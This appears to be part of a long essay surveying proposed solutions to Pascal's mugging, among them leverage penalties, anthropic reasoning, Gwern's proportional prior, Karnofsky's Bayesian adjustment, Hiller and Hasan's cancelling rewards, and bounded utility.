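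One reader objected that if a computer drew a number at random between 0 and 10^(10^27), the probability of it drawing 3 would be below the floor. Mennen replied that the chance of any real machine malfunctioning and producing a 3 is much greater than 1 in 10^(10^27).

The floor solves the listener's problem with evidence but undermines the leverage penalty. Even before the mugger offers any evidence, multiplying 10^(−10^26) by 3↑↑↑3 gives an inconceivably large number of lives. Yudkowsky adopted the penalty because he could see no other way to make expected utilities converge, and the floor removes it for the enormous payoffs that make it necessary. Mennen accepts this and concludes that the fault lies in letting utility grow without limit. In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, he denies that anyone who keeps linear utility should simply pay the mugger, arguing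 that without convergence the recommendation depends on which possibilities you choose to consider.

### Paying once lying no longer pays

Two days after Mennen, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued, without using a leverage penalty, that the listener should refuse at first and pay after the sky opens. He thinks the chance that the mugger is a Matrix Lord is far above five in a googolplex even before the sky opens. Even afterwards, he thinks it more likely that he himself is dreaming, hypnotised or insane. The evidence changes his probabilities, but he thinks the change in what the mugger could gain by lying matters more.

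A mugger who offers only a story can make five dollars from anyone who believes him, and so can anyone who copies him. Ordinary swindlers can't copy a mugger who tears open the sky, so paying him doesn't encourage them. Tearing open the sky is also far more trouble than five dollars is worth, and someone who could do it would have many easier ways to get money.

Mowshowitz bases this on the view that we should choose a general policy and take into account how other people will respond to it. Muggers carry guns and not bananas because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. If people also handed over their wallets to muggers holding bananas, muggers would bring bananas. In the same way, anyone who takes a stranger more seriously for saying 3↑↑↑↑3 instead of 3↑↑↑3 rewards strangers for saying larger numbers. Mowshowitz would ignore the difference when the only evidence for the number is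 that somebody said it. He would still care more about 20,000 birds than 2,000 if he could check the figures.

He also questions the assumption that a rational person must accept every bet that looks favourable given their probabilities. A trader who offers to bet with anyone at odds he considers fair will lose money to people who know more than he does. On this view, someone could refuse to stake his house against a penny without misstating his belief about the mugger.

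A commenter objected that the downsides Mowshowitz describes are modest, real-world ones, and that if utility is linear and there is no leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any number of swindles. Another added that someone who truly valued those lives in proportion to their number would keep paying false muggers until the money ran out, then look for more.

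Mowshowitz replied that his policy also affects beings outside our world. If people on other worlds reason as he does, they will make the same choice, and they can't all be in a position to save a googolplex others. He added that the mugger's own civilisation might never have built its simulations if its members had spent their time swindling one another with such stories. But these effects are at least as speculative as the mugger's promise, and Mowshowitz gives no calculation showing that they outweigh it. He also assumes that an unsupported offer is improbable enough to ignore, which is what the leverage penalty was meant to justify.

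His argument explains well why sensible people treat the two offers differently. But it applies only where someone might profit from deceiving you, so it can't help the physicist decide about his colleague's equations. She wants nothing from him, and if she is right, a googolplex lives still depend on what people do now.

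## Whether counting observers justifies the penalty

The leverage penalty works badly when the evidence is strong, but we might have to accept it anyway if it follows from a sound general way of reasoning about who and where we are. Hanson's argument for it treats you as a random draw from everyone who exists. Philosophers have studied two principles of this kind, which can lead to different conclusions about the mugger.

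### Two ways of counting

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour worlds with more observers like you, in proportion to their number, other things being equal. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and two on tails. Someone who knows only that they exist gives tails a probability of 1/2 by self-sampling alone and 2/3 if they also apply self-indication.

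A small version of the mugging has two possible worlds that start out equally probable. The honest world contains 1,000 people, and a mugger truthfully tells one of them that the other 999 will live only if that person pays. The false world contains a single person, who hears the same story from a liar. You have just heard the story.

On the self-sampling assumption, a random member of the honest world had one chance in 1,000 of hearing it, while the only member of the false world was certain to. The probability that the mugger is honest is therefore

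(1/2 × 1/1,000) / (1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/1,001

This is the leverage penalty. The self-indication assumption first multiplies the weight of the honest world by 1,000 because it has 1,000 times as many people. This cancels the penalty, so the probability goes back to 1/2.

The answer also depends on what the false world is like:

| The false world | Probability that the mugger is honest, self-sampling | The same, with self-indication |
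|---|---|---|
| 1 person, who hears the story | 1/1,001 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 people, 1 of whom hears it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 people, 10 of whom hear it | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| 1,000 people, all of whom hear it | 1/1,001 | 1/1,001 |

When the two worlds are the same size, the principles agree, and their answer depends only on how many people hear the story from a liar for each person who hears it from an honest mugger. In the second row, only one person in 1,000 has any leverage, yet there is no penalty. So the rarity of leverage counts against the mugger only if people without leverage often have experiences like yours, or if you self-sample and compare his world with a smaller one.

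The self-sampling figure also depends on which reference class you choose, meaning the group from which you count as a random draw. If that group contains only people who have heard the story, the probability in the first row rises from 1/1,001 to 1/2.

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) applies similar reasoning to the future of humanity. It compares a short history of 100 billion people with a long one of 100 trillion. In both, 10 billion people live through a dangerous period in which they can affect whether humanity survives, which makes them the most important people ever to live. We seem to be among them. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if history is short. Under self-sampling, someone who began 95% confident of a long history should therefore end up less than 2% confident. Self-indication would multiply the odds of a long history by 1,000 and restore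 the original 95%.

Mogensen denies that self-indication can do this, because he thinks it already cancels a different effect. You know that you occupy a particular place and time, and whichever history is true, only you occupy it. Self-sampling makes that fact 1,000 times more likely in the short history, and self-indication cancels that difference. He concludes that nothing is left to cancel the further evidence of your importance.

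His own figures undermine this. If your place and time would have an occupant in either history, you are among the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those live through the dangerous period in both histories, so your chance of being one of them is 10% either way. Learning that you are one therefore gives you no further evidence about how long history will be, and there is nothing left to cancel. Mogensen himself leans towards a different response, becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future, which amounts to applying a leverage penalty to ordinary people even when no mugger is involved.

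Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher illustrates a well-known problem with self-indication. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. In *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) still argues that self-indication is the better assumption and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. If he is right, the most direct argument for the leverage penalty fails. But self-indication also favours worlds where vast numbers of people hear the mugger's story from liars, so it may still support another form of the penalty.

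### One policy for every copy

Mennen tried to remove the factor of 1/n without first deciding between the two assumptions. He imagined that 3↑↑↑3 copies of you exist and that a being with power over all of them, disguised as an ordinary person, approaches one. The being tells that copy about his powers without offering evidence, and he kills all the others if the copy refuses to pay five dollars. No other copy experiences or hallucinates anything similar.

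Mennen thinks that in strange cases like this you should choose a policy in advance, as if for every copy at once. Take 1,000 copies, and let q be the probability of the story before anyone has been approached. Someone who waits for the mugger and then applies the leverage penalty expects to save about

(q / 1,000) × 999 ≈ q

lives by paying. Someone who chooses in advance expects a policy of paying to save 999q. The missing factor was the chance that the copy he approached would be you, and this makes no difference when every copy follows the same policy. With 3↑↑↑3 copies, the expected gain is about q × 3↑↑↑3. Since the story takes few words to tell, Mennen argues that q cannot be anywhere near as low as 1/3↑↑↑3.

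Refusing to choose in this way can make you reject a deal that you would earlier have wanted to bind yourself to accept. Consider again the two equally probable worlds, with 1,000 people if the mugger is honest and one if the mugger is lying, and suppose the mugger wants something whose loss would be as bad as ten deaths. In advance, a policy of handing it over has an expected gain of 999/2 − 10, or 489.5 lives. Once you have heard the story, self-sampling puts the expected gain at 999/1,001 − 10, a loss of about nine lives.

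For someone with linear utility, choosing a policy in advance gives the same results as self-indication. Suppose a coin toss creates either one person or two, and each person created may risk $1.90 to win $1 if there are two. A policy of accepting loses $1.90 half the time and wins $2 in total the other half, so it is worth adopting. The policy breaks even when each person risks $2 to win $1, which are fair odds for someone who gives the two-person world a probability of 2/3, as self-indication does.

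### False muggers in ever larger worlds

Critics replied that Mennen had left out a much more likely world. That world also contains 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, but nobody in it has special powers, and ordinary liars approach people at the usual rate. If one copy in 10 billion meets such a liar, an enormous number of copies would each lose five dollars under a policy of paying.

To compare the two worlds, let p be the probability of the honest one, f the probability of the false one, and n the number of copies in each. Suppose again that five dollars given to charity would save a thousandth of a life. Paying is then the better policy only if

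p × n > f × n × 10^−10 × 10^−3

The n cancels, leaving the condition that p/f is greater than 10^−13. A being who runs universes and wants five dollars may well be less likely than that, and he can't improve his offer by naming a larger number. This reply gives the verdict the leverage penalty was meant to give, without penalizing the prior. It also allows evidence to change the verdict. If liars can fake a burning sky only a trillionth as often as they can tell the story, the required ratio falls to 10^−25, and it may be right to pay.

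Mennen accepted this as a good point but replied with a larger world. There may be N² copies of you, where N is 3↑↑↑3. Honest muggers approach N of these copies, each mugger has power over N others, and nobody meets a liar. This story is only slightly more complicated than the first but has N times as much at stake, so it favours paying. His critic can reply that there may be N² copies who meet only liars, which favours refusing. Mennen then proposes N³ copies, of whom N² meet honest muggers, and so on.

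Whoever adds the last world wins. Mennen compares the exchange to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which you can group in two ways:

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1

The series has no sum, and the comparison understates the problem for linear utility because the amounts at stake in the mugging grow at every step. Mennen at first claimed that linear utility requires paying the mugger, but withdrew the claim for this reason.

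Hanson's argument does not prevent this. It limits how much one randomly placed person can expect to achieve alone, but the effect of a shared policy can be as large as the whole population. The comparison between policies converges only if the expected population is finite or something else limits what a policy can achieve. For the expected population to be finite, the probability that n people exist must fall roughly faster than 1/n². The combined prior doesn't ensure this, because it applies no leverage penalty to populations that nobody can affect.

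Self-indication also fails to give usable probabilities when the expected population is infinite. Suppose world n has probability 1/2^n and contains 2^n observers. Self-indication multiplies the two, so every world gets the same weight, and infinitely many equal weights can't be scaled to add up to one. Self-sampling avoids this problem because it leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but unlike self-indication, it doesn't agree with choosing a policy in advance.

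### Dividing value instead of belief

Convergence is easier to achieve if there is a fixed total of value to share out. One way to do this is to give each person's experiences a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and define a world's value as the weighted average of how good those experiences are. Like Yudkowsky's "reality fluid", this puts an upper limit on utility.

If a world has n people with equal weights, each holds a share of 1/n. This is the number that the leverage penalty applies to belief. Suppose a mugger's story has probability q without any penalty, that paying would save n lives, and that paying costs as much as losing c lives. The two approaches then give the following contributions to expected utility:

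penalty on belief: (q / n) × (n − c)

shared value: q × (n − c) / n

These are equal, so both approaches recommend the same choice about the mugger as long as they treat every other hypothesis in the same way. But someone using one approach thinks the story is almost certainly false, while someone using the other takes it more seriously and thinks each life, including their own, counts for less if it is true.

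A side bet can distinguish someone who applies the penalty from someone who shares out value, but only if the prize keeps its value in the larger world. In the first of the small worlds above, suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the mugger is honest. Someone who applies the penalty values it at about a tenth of a cent. Someone who shares out value still thinks the mugger has an even chance of being honest, so they would pay up to 50 cents if a dollar is worth the same to them in either world. But if their own dollar also counts for a thousandth as much in the world of 1,000 people, the ticket is worth exactly 1/1,001 of a dollar to both people, and no other bet will separate them. Mennen's earlier test, a bet on an unrelated proposition, therefore works only on someone whose winnings don't lose value in the larger world.

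In an infinite population the shares can't be equal, so some people must count for more than others. Carlsmith considers weights that favour people whom a computer program can easily pick out. He imagines giving a man in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of an identical man in room 100, and telling the second man that his room number is the reason. He thinks this looks like a form of prejudice if both men are equally real.

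### Can preferences separate probability from utility?

In Savage's decision theory, a person's choices completely fix their probabilities, but only under strong assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world and that, for each outcome, some act would bring it about in every state. Critics have asked what act could bring total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. The mugging raises the same difficulty, because we need a prize that is worth the same whether or not 3↑↑↑3 other people exist. If two people disagree about what such a prize would be, Savage's method can assign them different probabilities even though they make the same choices.

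Jeffrey's theory does without these assumptions. In it, people rank propositions, such as "the mugger is honest and I pay", and a proposition's utility measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) interprets a theorem that derives numerical probabilities and utilities in Jeffrey's model, and restates another about how far these numbers are unique.

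Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, shows what the second theorem allows. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero. Then you can replace probabilities P and utilities U by

P′ = P × (1 + cU)

U′ = aU / (1 + cU)

where a is positive and 1 + cU is positive for every proposition. The new utilities put every proposition in the same order as the old ones. Each product of probability and utility changes only by the constant factor a, so the new numbers still work as expected utilities.

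For example, suppose no proposition has a utility as high as 1. Some great good has probability 0.001 and utility 0.999, and its absence has probability 0.999 and utility −0.001. Setting a = 1 and c = −1 multiplies the great good's probability by 0.001 and divides its utility by the same number:

| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Equivalent description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999 |

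Both descriptions fit the same preferences. If other goods have utilities ever closer to 1, their new utilities grow without limit while their new probabilities shrink to compensate. In this theory, someone whose utility has an upper limit can therefore have the same preferences as someone whose utility has no upper limit but who thinks great goods are less probable.

The leverage penalty differs somewhat from the change Broome describes. The penalty divides the probabilities of "the mugger is honest and I pay" and "the mugger is honest and I refuse" by the same n. Broome's change depends on utility, so it can greatly reduce the first probability while hardly changing the second. The theorem shows that preferences may not determine how to separate belief from value, but it doesn't show that every leverage penalty is really a limit on utility.

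If utility has no limit in either direction, c must be zero, because a positive c would make 1 + cU negative for bad enough news, and a negative c would do so for good enough news. Someone who values lives saved and lives lost linearly without limit, and whose preferences fit the theory, therefore has definite probabilities. Their refusal to pay the mugger cannot be redescribed as valuing the lives less.

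Broome notes that the theory allows unbounded utilities because it doesn't let anyone assign arbitrary probabilities to prizes, as the St Petersburg gamble does. But its axioms also rule out infinite expected values. A person with unbounded utilities can satisfy the axioms only if their probabilities already fall fast enough as utilities grow, and the theory gives no reason why they should.

James Joyce found another way to determine the probabilities. To the preferences in Jeffrey's theory, he added judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, and he gave these judgements their own axioms. If we can make such judgements without first asking what we would choose, we can keep belief and value separate even when utility is bounded. Hanson's argument depends on this distinction because he gives a reason to think the mugger's story is unlikely, not to care less about the people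 in it.

### Locating yourself with a computer program

Solomonoff's prior might seem to supply the penalty automatically. A program could generate your observations by simulating a world and then picking one observer in it. Picking one of 1,000 people by number takes about 10 bits, which multiplies the probability by about 1/1,000. In general, picking one of n people takes about log₂ n bits and multiplies the probability by about 1/n. The leverage penalty would then be part of the complexity penalty, and both would follow from Occam's razor.

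But a program could pick out a person by description instead of by number. "The person the mugger approached" is equally short however many other people there are. Someone who holds the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people is likely to be unusually easy to describe, so the penalty could disappear in the case it was meant to handle.

In an essay on this use of the prior, Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what the prior implies about our place in the world. Its supporters usually assume that the shortest program simulates the world in one part and locates the observer in another. He finds little argument for this, since a shorter program might use the same bits for both.

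Even if the assumption holds, some observers will be easier to locate than others who are exactly like them. Carlsmith illustrates this with people in numbered rooms, using a version of the prior in which each extra binary digit divides the probability by three. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than 1, so you would be 27 times more likely to find yourself in room 1 than in room 10. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, you would give room 1 a probability of 75% and accept a bet that wins $30 there and loses $70 in room 2, because its expected gain is $5. But accepting it both times guarantees a total loss of $40.

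Carlsmith admits that real programs probably wouldn't use room numbers. His larger complaint is that nobody knows what they would use. He imagines a fair coin toss that creates ten people on heads and 90 on tails, in rooms with various hats, prime numbers and singing pigeons. Self-sampling gives heads a probability of 1/2 and self-indication gives it 1/10. The prior over programs gives no answer until someone finds the shortest way to pick out each person. A program that chooses at random among observers would behave like self-sampling, while one that can pick out each observer with equally short code would behave like self-indication.

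He does see one advantage in the approach, which is that it can assign sensible probabilities to being each of infinitely many observers because it doesn't have to treat them equally. But he denies that our guesses about its results resemble the rough calculations people make with Bayes's theorem. Someone who estimates how far to trust a negative medical test is doing a simplified version of the ideal calculation, while someone who guesses how the shortest program would locate them is only guessing at the result.

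## Other reasons to disbelieve the mugger

Few people who refuse the mugger have a theory about how to count observers. They think he is lying, and they grow more sure of it as he promises more. If ordinary suspicion lowered his credibility as fast as he could raise his offer, nobody would need a leverage penalty.

### Going first in a game of numbers

The philosopher Peter Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom's dialogue in the same issue of *Analysis*. His article, *Counting on numbers*, opens with a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Hardly anyone would agree to go first. Baumann then changes the rules so that the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the condition means that m is greater than n. Bostrom's Pascal goes first by committing himself to the same probability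 whatever the mugger promises, so the mugger only has to name a bigger number.

Baumann thinks Pascal should have given larger promises lower probabilities. The blog post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to keep a promise of any size. Pascal doubts that the magic exists, but if it does, a quadrillion happy days may be no harder to deliver than ten.

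A commenter on the post defended Baumann with the example of a card trick. Suppose you think there is one chance in 10^30 that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. If he promises only an easy card trick, you would put the chance of seeing it at perhaps 80%, so the probability depends on what he promises. But that is because people can do card tricks without magic. The chance that he does the trick by magic is still tiny, and only magic could produce a quadrillion happy days. Pascal's probability should therefore fall steeply while the mugger promises sums that a rich man might have, then level off near the probability that he has magical powers.

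The tendency of liars to exaggerate doesn't lower the probability fast enough either. Let h be the chance that an honest mugger with unlimited powers would promise exactly a googolplex days, and l the chance that a liar would. By Bayes's theorem, hearing that promise multiplies the odds that the mugger is honest by h/l. Since l can't be more than 1, the promise can cut the odds by a factor of a googolplex only if h is at most one in a googolplex. That is hard to believe, because a googolplex is one of the first enormous numbers people think of. If a liar is a million times as likely to name it as an honest mugger, the odds fall only by a factor of a million, far too little to offset a prize of a googolplex days.

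Hiller and Hasan add that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger lacks them. If such a being is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary crook to ask for a wallet, the odds that the mugger has these powers fall by another factor of a thousand. This is a good reason to trust him less, but the factor is the same however much he promises.

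### Gwern's proportional prior

The blogger Gwern sides with Baumann. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that Pascal could not have given every possible promise the same minimum probability, because infinitely many copies of a positive number add up to infinity. But the probabilities would have to add up to one only if exactly one of the possibilities could be true, as in a lottery over all the whole numbers. "He would keep a promise of 10 days" and "he would keep a promise of 1,000 days" can both be true.

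Gwern then asks how fast the probability should fall. If it falls more slowly than the promise grows, a patient mugger can keep raising his offer until the victim accepts. If it falls faster, the mugger can break his offer up. Instead of asking for $20 once, he asks for a penny 2,000 times, each time promising a small reward that the victim finds credible. Gwern therefore recommends a probability that falls in exact proportion to the promise. The victim's expected return is then a constant multiple, c, of the price:

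P(promise kept) = c × price / promised reward

If c is below 1, the victim refuses every offer, whether whole or split into smaller ones. If c is above 1, he pays, but each broken promise lowers c until he stops, which limits his losses. A mugger who really had powers could raise c by showing some evidence of them.

The price has to appear in this formula for the argument to work. Suppose the probability of receiving a reward of N were c/N, whatever the price. Every offer would then have the same expected reward, c, so a victim who refused to pay $20 might still pay a penny 2,000 times. If the probability depends only on the reward, it must be the same for rewards of every size for splitting an offer to make no difference, and that is the assumption that got Pascal into trouble. Including the price avoids this, but it implies that a promise becomes more credible when the victim has to pay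 more for it. A victim could protect himself more simply by noticing that 2,000 penny offers from one man add up to a $20 offer.

Gwern tries to justify the proportional prior without referring to muggers. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in our mathematical language, but in other languages its shortest description might be 3↑↑↑↑3 symbols long. Gwern guesses that if we averaged over all languages, a number's complexity would equal its size. But a language in which 3↑↑↑↑3 takes that long to write is itself enormously complicated to specify in ours, and averaging gives it the same weight as simple ones. Also, a complexity of N bits would give a prior of 2^−N, which falls far faster than 1/N. Gwern offers the idea only as an intuition and invites someone to formalise it.

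### Karnofsky's adjustment for unreliable estimates

*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an argument that does not depend on the mugger's honesty. It starts with a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Because most beers are not excellent, a few excellent reviews are weak evidence that a particular beer is.

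Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way. Suppose experience has taught you that the value of your actions follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone now estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in the estimate is also normal, with variance s². Bayes's theorem gives a weighted average of the two means, in which each weight is the inverse of the variance:

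posterior mean = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (s² + 1)

The mugger's figure is so unreliable that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore sets the standard deviation of the error, s, equal to X, which gives

posterior mean = X / (X² + 1)

This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so a bigger promise makes the offer worse. Karnofsky contrasts this with the usual form of caution, which allows a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless. That still leaves an expected value of 0.0001X, so a large enough X would justify paying the mugger.

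The result depends on how fast the error grows with the estimate:

| Estimate X | Error variance stays at 1 | Error variance equals X | Error variance equals X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10^100 | 5 × 10^99 | almost exactly 1 | 10^−100 |

Assuming that the error is proportional to the estimate is reasonable when someone reached the estimate by multiplying several guesses together. The assumption fits the mugger less naturally, because he either has the powers he claims or made the number up.

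The result also depends on the bell curve's thin tails, which make extreme values extraordinarily rare. Relative to the density at 0, the prior density at X is e^(−X²/2), which is about 10^−22 when X is 10 and about 10^−217,000 when X is 1,000. Nearly all the disbelief comes from this prior. When the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of X is about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0, however large X is, so the estimate itself hardly counts against the mugger. The prior falls much faster than the leverage penalty, which falls only as 1/X. Under this prior and Yudkowsky's limit on the evidence a person could gather in a century, nobody could ever learn that an action was more than about 20 trillion standard deviations better than average.

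With thicker tails, expected value can again favor paying the mugger. Suppose the chance that an action does at least X units of good is X^−a for some constant a, and that the mugger's word is equally weak evidence however much he promises. The promised good then adds roughly X × X^−a, or X^(1−a), to the expected value of paying. For a promise of 10^100 units, that is 10^−50 if a is 1.5 but 10^50 if a is 0.5.

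In a comment on GiveWell's post, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, will probably score lower on the next. But he denied that the mugger's case follows a normal distribution, or a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. Karnofsky answered that these distributions were more reasonable approximations for such cases than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them. Karnofsky later described the "crucial question" as whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. This is the right question, but Baumann's argument left it open.

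### Can experience support so low a prior?

The main published reply is *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* by Steven Kaas (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity whose work Karnofsky had criticised, paid for it. Kaas argues that Karnofsky's models give negligible weight to enormous benefits only because their priors practically rule such benefits out from the start, and that nobody has grounds for such priors. He still does not recommend paying muggers.

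One piece of evidence, which Kaas quotes from Carl Shulman, is that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. But a normal distribution gives a charity only one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the median. Anyone who had used that prior would have been almost certain that no charity could be as effective as some real ones are.

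Kaas also doubts that a person's own life is a good guide to extreme cases. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere may expect the first swan they see in the south to be white, but they would be wrong to be a million-to-one confident, because swans may be different there. Similarly, we can learn little from the results of everyday good deeds about actions that affect the whole future.

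His most effective example is an imaginary coin that always lands heads if a vast future exists and we can save it, and is otherwise fair. If dozens of heads in a row would begin to change your mind, your prior for such a future can't be as low as the adjustment requires. Kaas similarly asks whether it would really take about log₂(3↑↑↑3) heads to convince you that the mugger was telling the truth. This resembles Jaynes's exercise and has the same effect on the normal prior as the burning sky has on the leverage penalty.

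Sceptics who adopt a milder prior must still take evidence into account. Suppose the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars follows a power law, with a minimum of 10 and a = 1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Kaas thinks evidence can overcome odds like these. When you meet an acquaintance in a foreign country, the prior odds against it being them may be billions to one, but a good look at their face is enough to convince you.

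Karnofsky replied that he had never meant to rule out charities that make a strong case for their impact. He also said that his prior was about how much better one action is than the alternatives, not how many lives it saves. Helping one person may lead that person to help others, so ordinary good deeds also have some small chance of an enormous effect. A 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives may therefore be far less than 10^20 times better than an even chance of saving one.

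This reply is more persuasive than Karnofsky's bell-curve argument, but it requires the alternatives to paying to have vast expected benefits of their own, rather than requiring the mugger's story to be almost impossible.

### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan develop that idea in the rest of their dialogue, where they class the mugging as a deeper problem than the St Petersburg gamble. Richard Jeffrey dismissed the gamble on the grounds that anyone who offers it is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. That reply doesn't work against the mugger, who already grants that he is probably lying and needs only some chance that he isn't. The gamble also requires a coin and someone to run the game, whereas anyone can imagine at any time that the next person they meet is secretly the mugger and would reward them for an unprompted gift, so a decision theory that couldn't handle this would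 be in trouble everywhere.

As Pascal is about to hand over his wallet, a stranger asks him how likely it is that one of the mugger's companions will give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that Pascal must not give a probability of zero to anything possible. Pascal decides that the reward for refusing is no less likely than the reward for paying. The two possible rewards cancel out, leaving only the loss of the wallet to consider, so he keeps it.

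The idea resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's success by decision-theoretic salience, their term for whether someone has included a possibility in their calculation. The mugger makes Pascal include the fantastic rewards for paying but not the equally fantastic rewards for refusing. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* similarly argued that anyone who takes the mugger's offer seriously should also consider that he may be an evil tempter.

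Hiller and Hasan let Pascal disregard a newly salient possibility only if he can match it with one he had overlooked, on the other side of the choice, that has the same probability and the same value. If the mugger raises a whole series of possibilities, Pascal needs a matching series, paired with the first one to one. It is not enough that a probability is small:

- **Driving.** A single car journey has only a minute chance of making climate change noticeably worse. It also has some chance of making things better, but a smaller one, so the two don't cancel and the driver should count the difference.
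- **A blow to the head.** The mugger might knock Pascal out at any of a vast number of instants in the next few seconds, and the chance at each instant is negligible. But each of those chances is smaller if Pascal steps back, so he should step back.
- **A flying wallet.** If Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink. If he keeps it, it might just as well land in his own. He can ignore both possibilities.

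They regard their solution as consistent with classical decision theory because Pascal doesn't round any probability down to zero or limit utility. He considers the fantastic outcomes of both options, finds that they have equal expected value, and decides by the remaining outcomes. The rule also doesn't undermine the case for asteroid defence, since nobody has reason to think that failing to look for asteroids is as likely to save us from one as looking for them.

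### What if the possibilities do not quite cancel?

Yudkowsky had considered this kind of answer in *Pascal's Mugging* and rejected it for finite rewards. He wrote that if the probabilities differed at all, the "tiny differentials" between them would dominate the decision of a machine that calculated expected utility. Kaas also asks why the good and bad effects of paying should be symmetrical.

Suppose Pascal thinks that paying has a 10^−20 chance of bringing him 10^100 happy days, and that the chance is smaller by one part in a trillion if he refuses. The difference between the two probabilities is 10^−32, so paying has an advantage of

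10^−32 × 10^100 = 10^68 happy days

The two probabilities would have to agree to within one part in 10^80 to bring this below the one happy day his wallet is worth. For a prize of a googolplex days, they would have to agree to about a googol decimal places.

The best defence of Hiller and Hasan is that symmetrical ignorance can make expected values exactly equal. If two sealed jars of beans come from the same shelf, you can be nearly certain that they contain different numbers and still expect exactly as many in one as in the other, because you know the same things about both. Hiller and Hasan's stranger argues in this way. He admits that some of the fantastic possibilities may be likelier than others, but says that Pascal has no reason to give either set the greater expected value.

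This argument works for a person alone at home who wonders whether scratching his nose will save a googolplex lives. But the mugger has said that he will reward Pascal for paying, and even an unreliable promise makes the two cases different. Hiller and Hasan answer that his words should not make Pascal more confident that he has magical powers, since a being with such powers wouldn't want the wallet. But doubting his powers lowers the chance of a reward from him whether Pascal pays or refuses, so it doesn't make the two chances equal. They are equal only if the mugger, supposing he does have powers, is as likely to reward Pascal for refusing as for paying, and he has just said that he will reward paying. He might be lying to test Pascal's good sense, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were exactly as likely as his telling the truth.

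The imbalance could also favour refusing. Pascal would then keep his wallet, but for a bizarre reason unrelated to its contents. He would also have to refuse if the mugger asked only for a button from his coat, or offered him 100 livres in cash to take the deal.

A further difficulty arises if the fantastic possibilities form an infinite series, as they do under a complexity penalty. Suppose the possible rewards for paying contribute 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to its expected utility, and the possible rewards for refusing contribute the same amounts. If equal amounts are paired, everything cancels. But someone could instead pair the 1 for refusing with the 2 for paying, the 2 with the 4, and so on. The amount for paying is then larger in every pair, and the 1 for paying is left over. Hiller and Hasan's condition selects the pairing of equals, which is surely more natural. But classical decision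 theory doesn't supply that condition, so in this case they have added a rule to the theory.

Where the sums are finite, Pascal may not know which way the imbalance goes. If he values happy days without limit and 10^68 of them depend on the answer, he should spend the rest of his life trying to find out, because even a slight chance of succeeding is worth far more to him than his wallet. In ordinary life, not knowing would be a good reason to stop thinking about the question.

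## Bounded utility and its price

Someone who values happy days without limit has to take seriously even the faintest chance of a googolplex of them. An upper limit on utility would let them give the mugger's story whatever probability they think it deserves and still refuse, because no prize he names would be good enough to make up for its improbability. This remedy drops the principle of unbounded utility and leaves the rules for belief unchanged.

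### A scale that stops at one

Suppose no outcome can have a utility above 1, and five dollars are worth 10^−12. If you give the mugger's story a probability of 10^−20, the most you can expect to gain by paying is

10^−20 × 1 = 10^−20

which is a hundred-millionth of what the five dollars are worth. The mugger gains nothing by raising his promise from a googol lives to 3↑↑↑3, since neither is worth more than 1.

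One curve of this kind gives n saved lives a utility of

u(n) = n / (n + 10^9)

For small numbers the curve is almost straight, so 20,000 lives are worth nearly ten times as much as 2,000. If five dollars would save a thousandth of a life elsewhere, the five dollars are worth 10^−12, as in the example. A billion lives are worth 1/2, and the value approaches 1 as the number of lives grows but never reaches it.

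Suppose the sky opens, and you judge this a trillion times more likely if the mugger's claim is true than if it is false. Your probability that the claim is true then rises from 10^−20 to about 10^−8.

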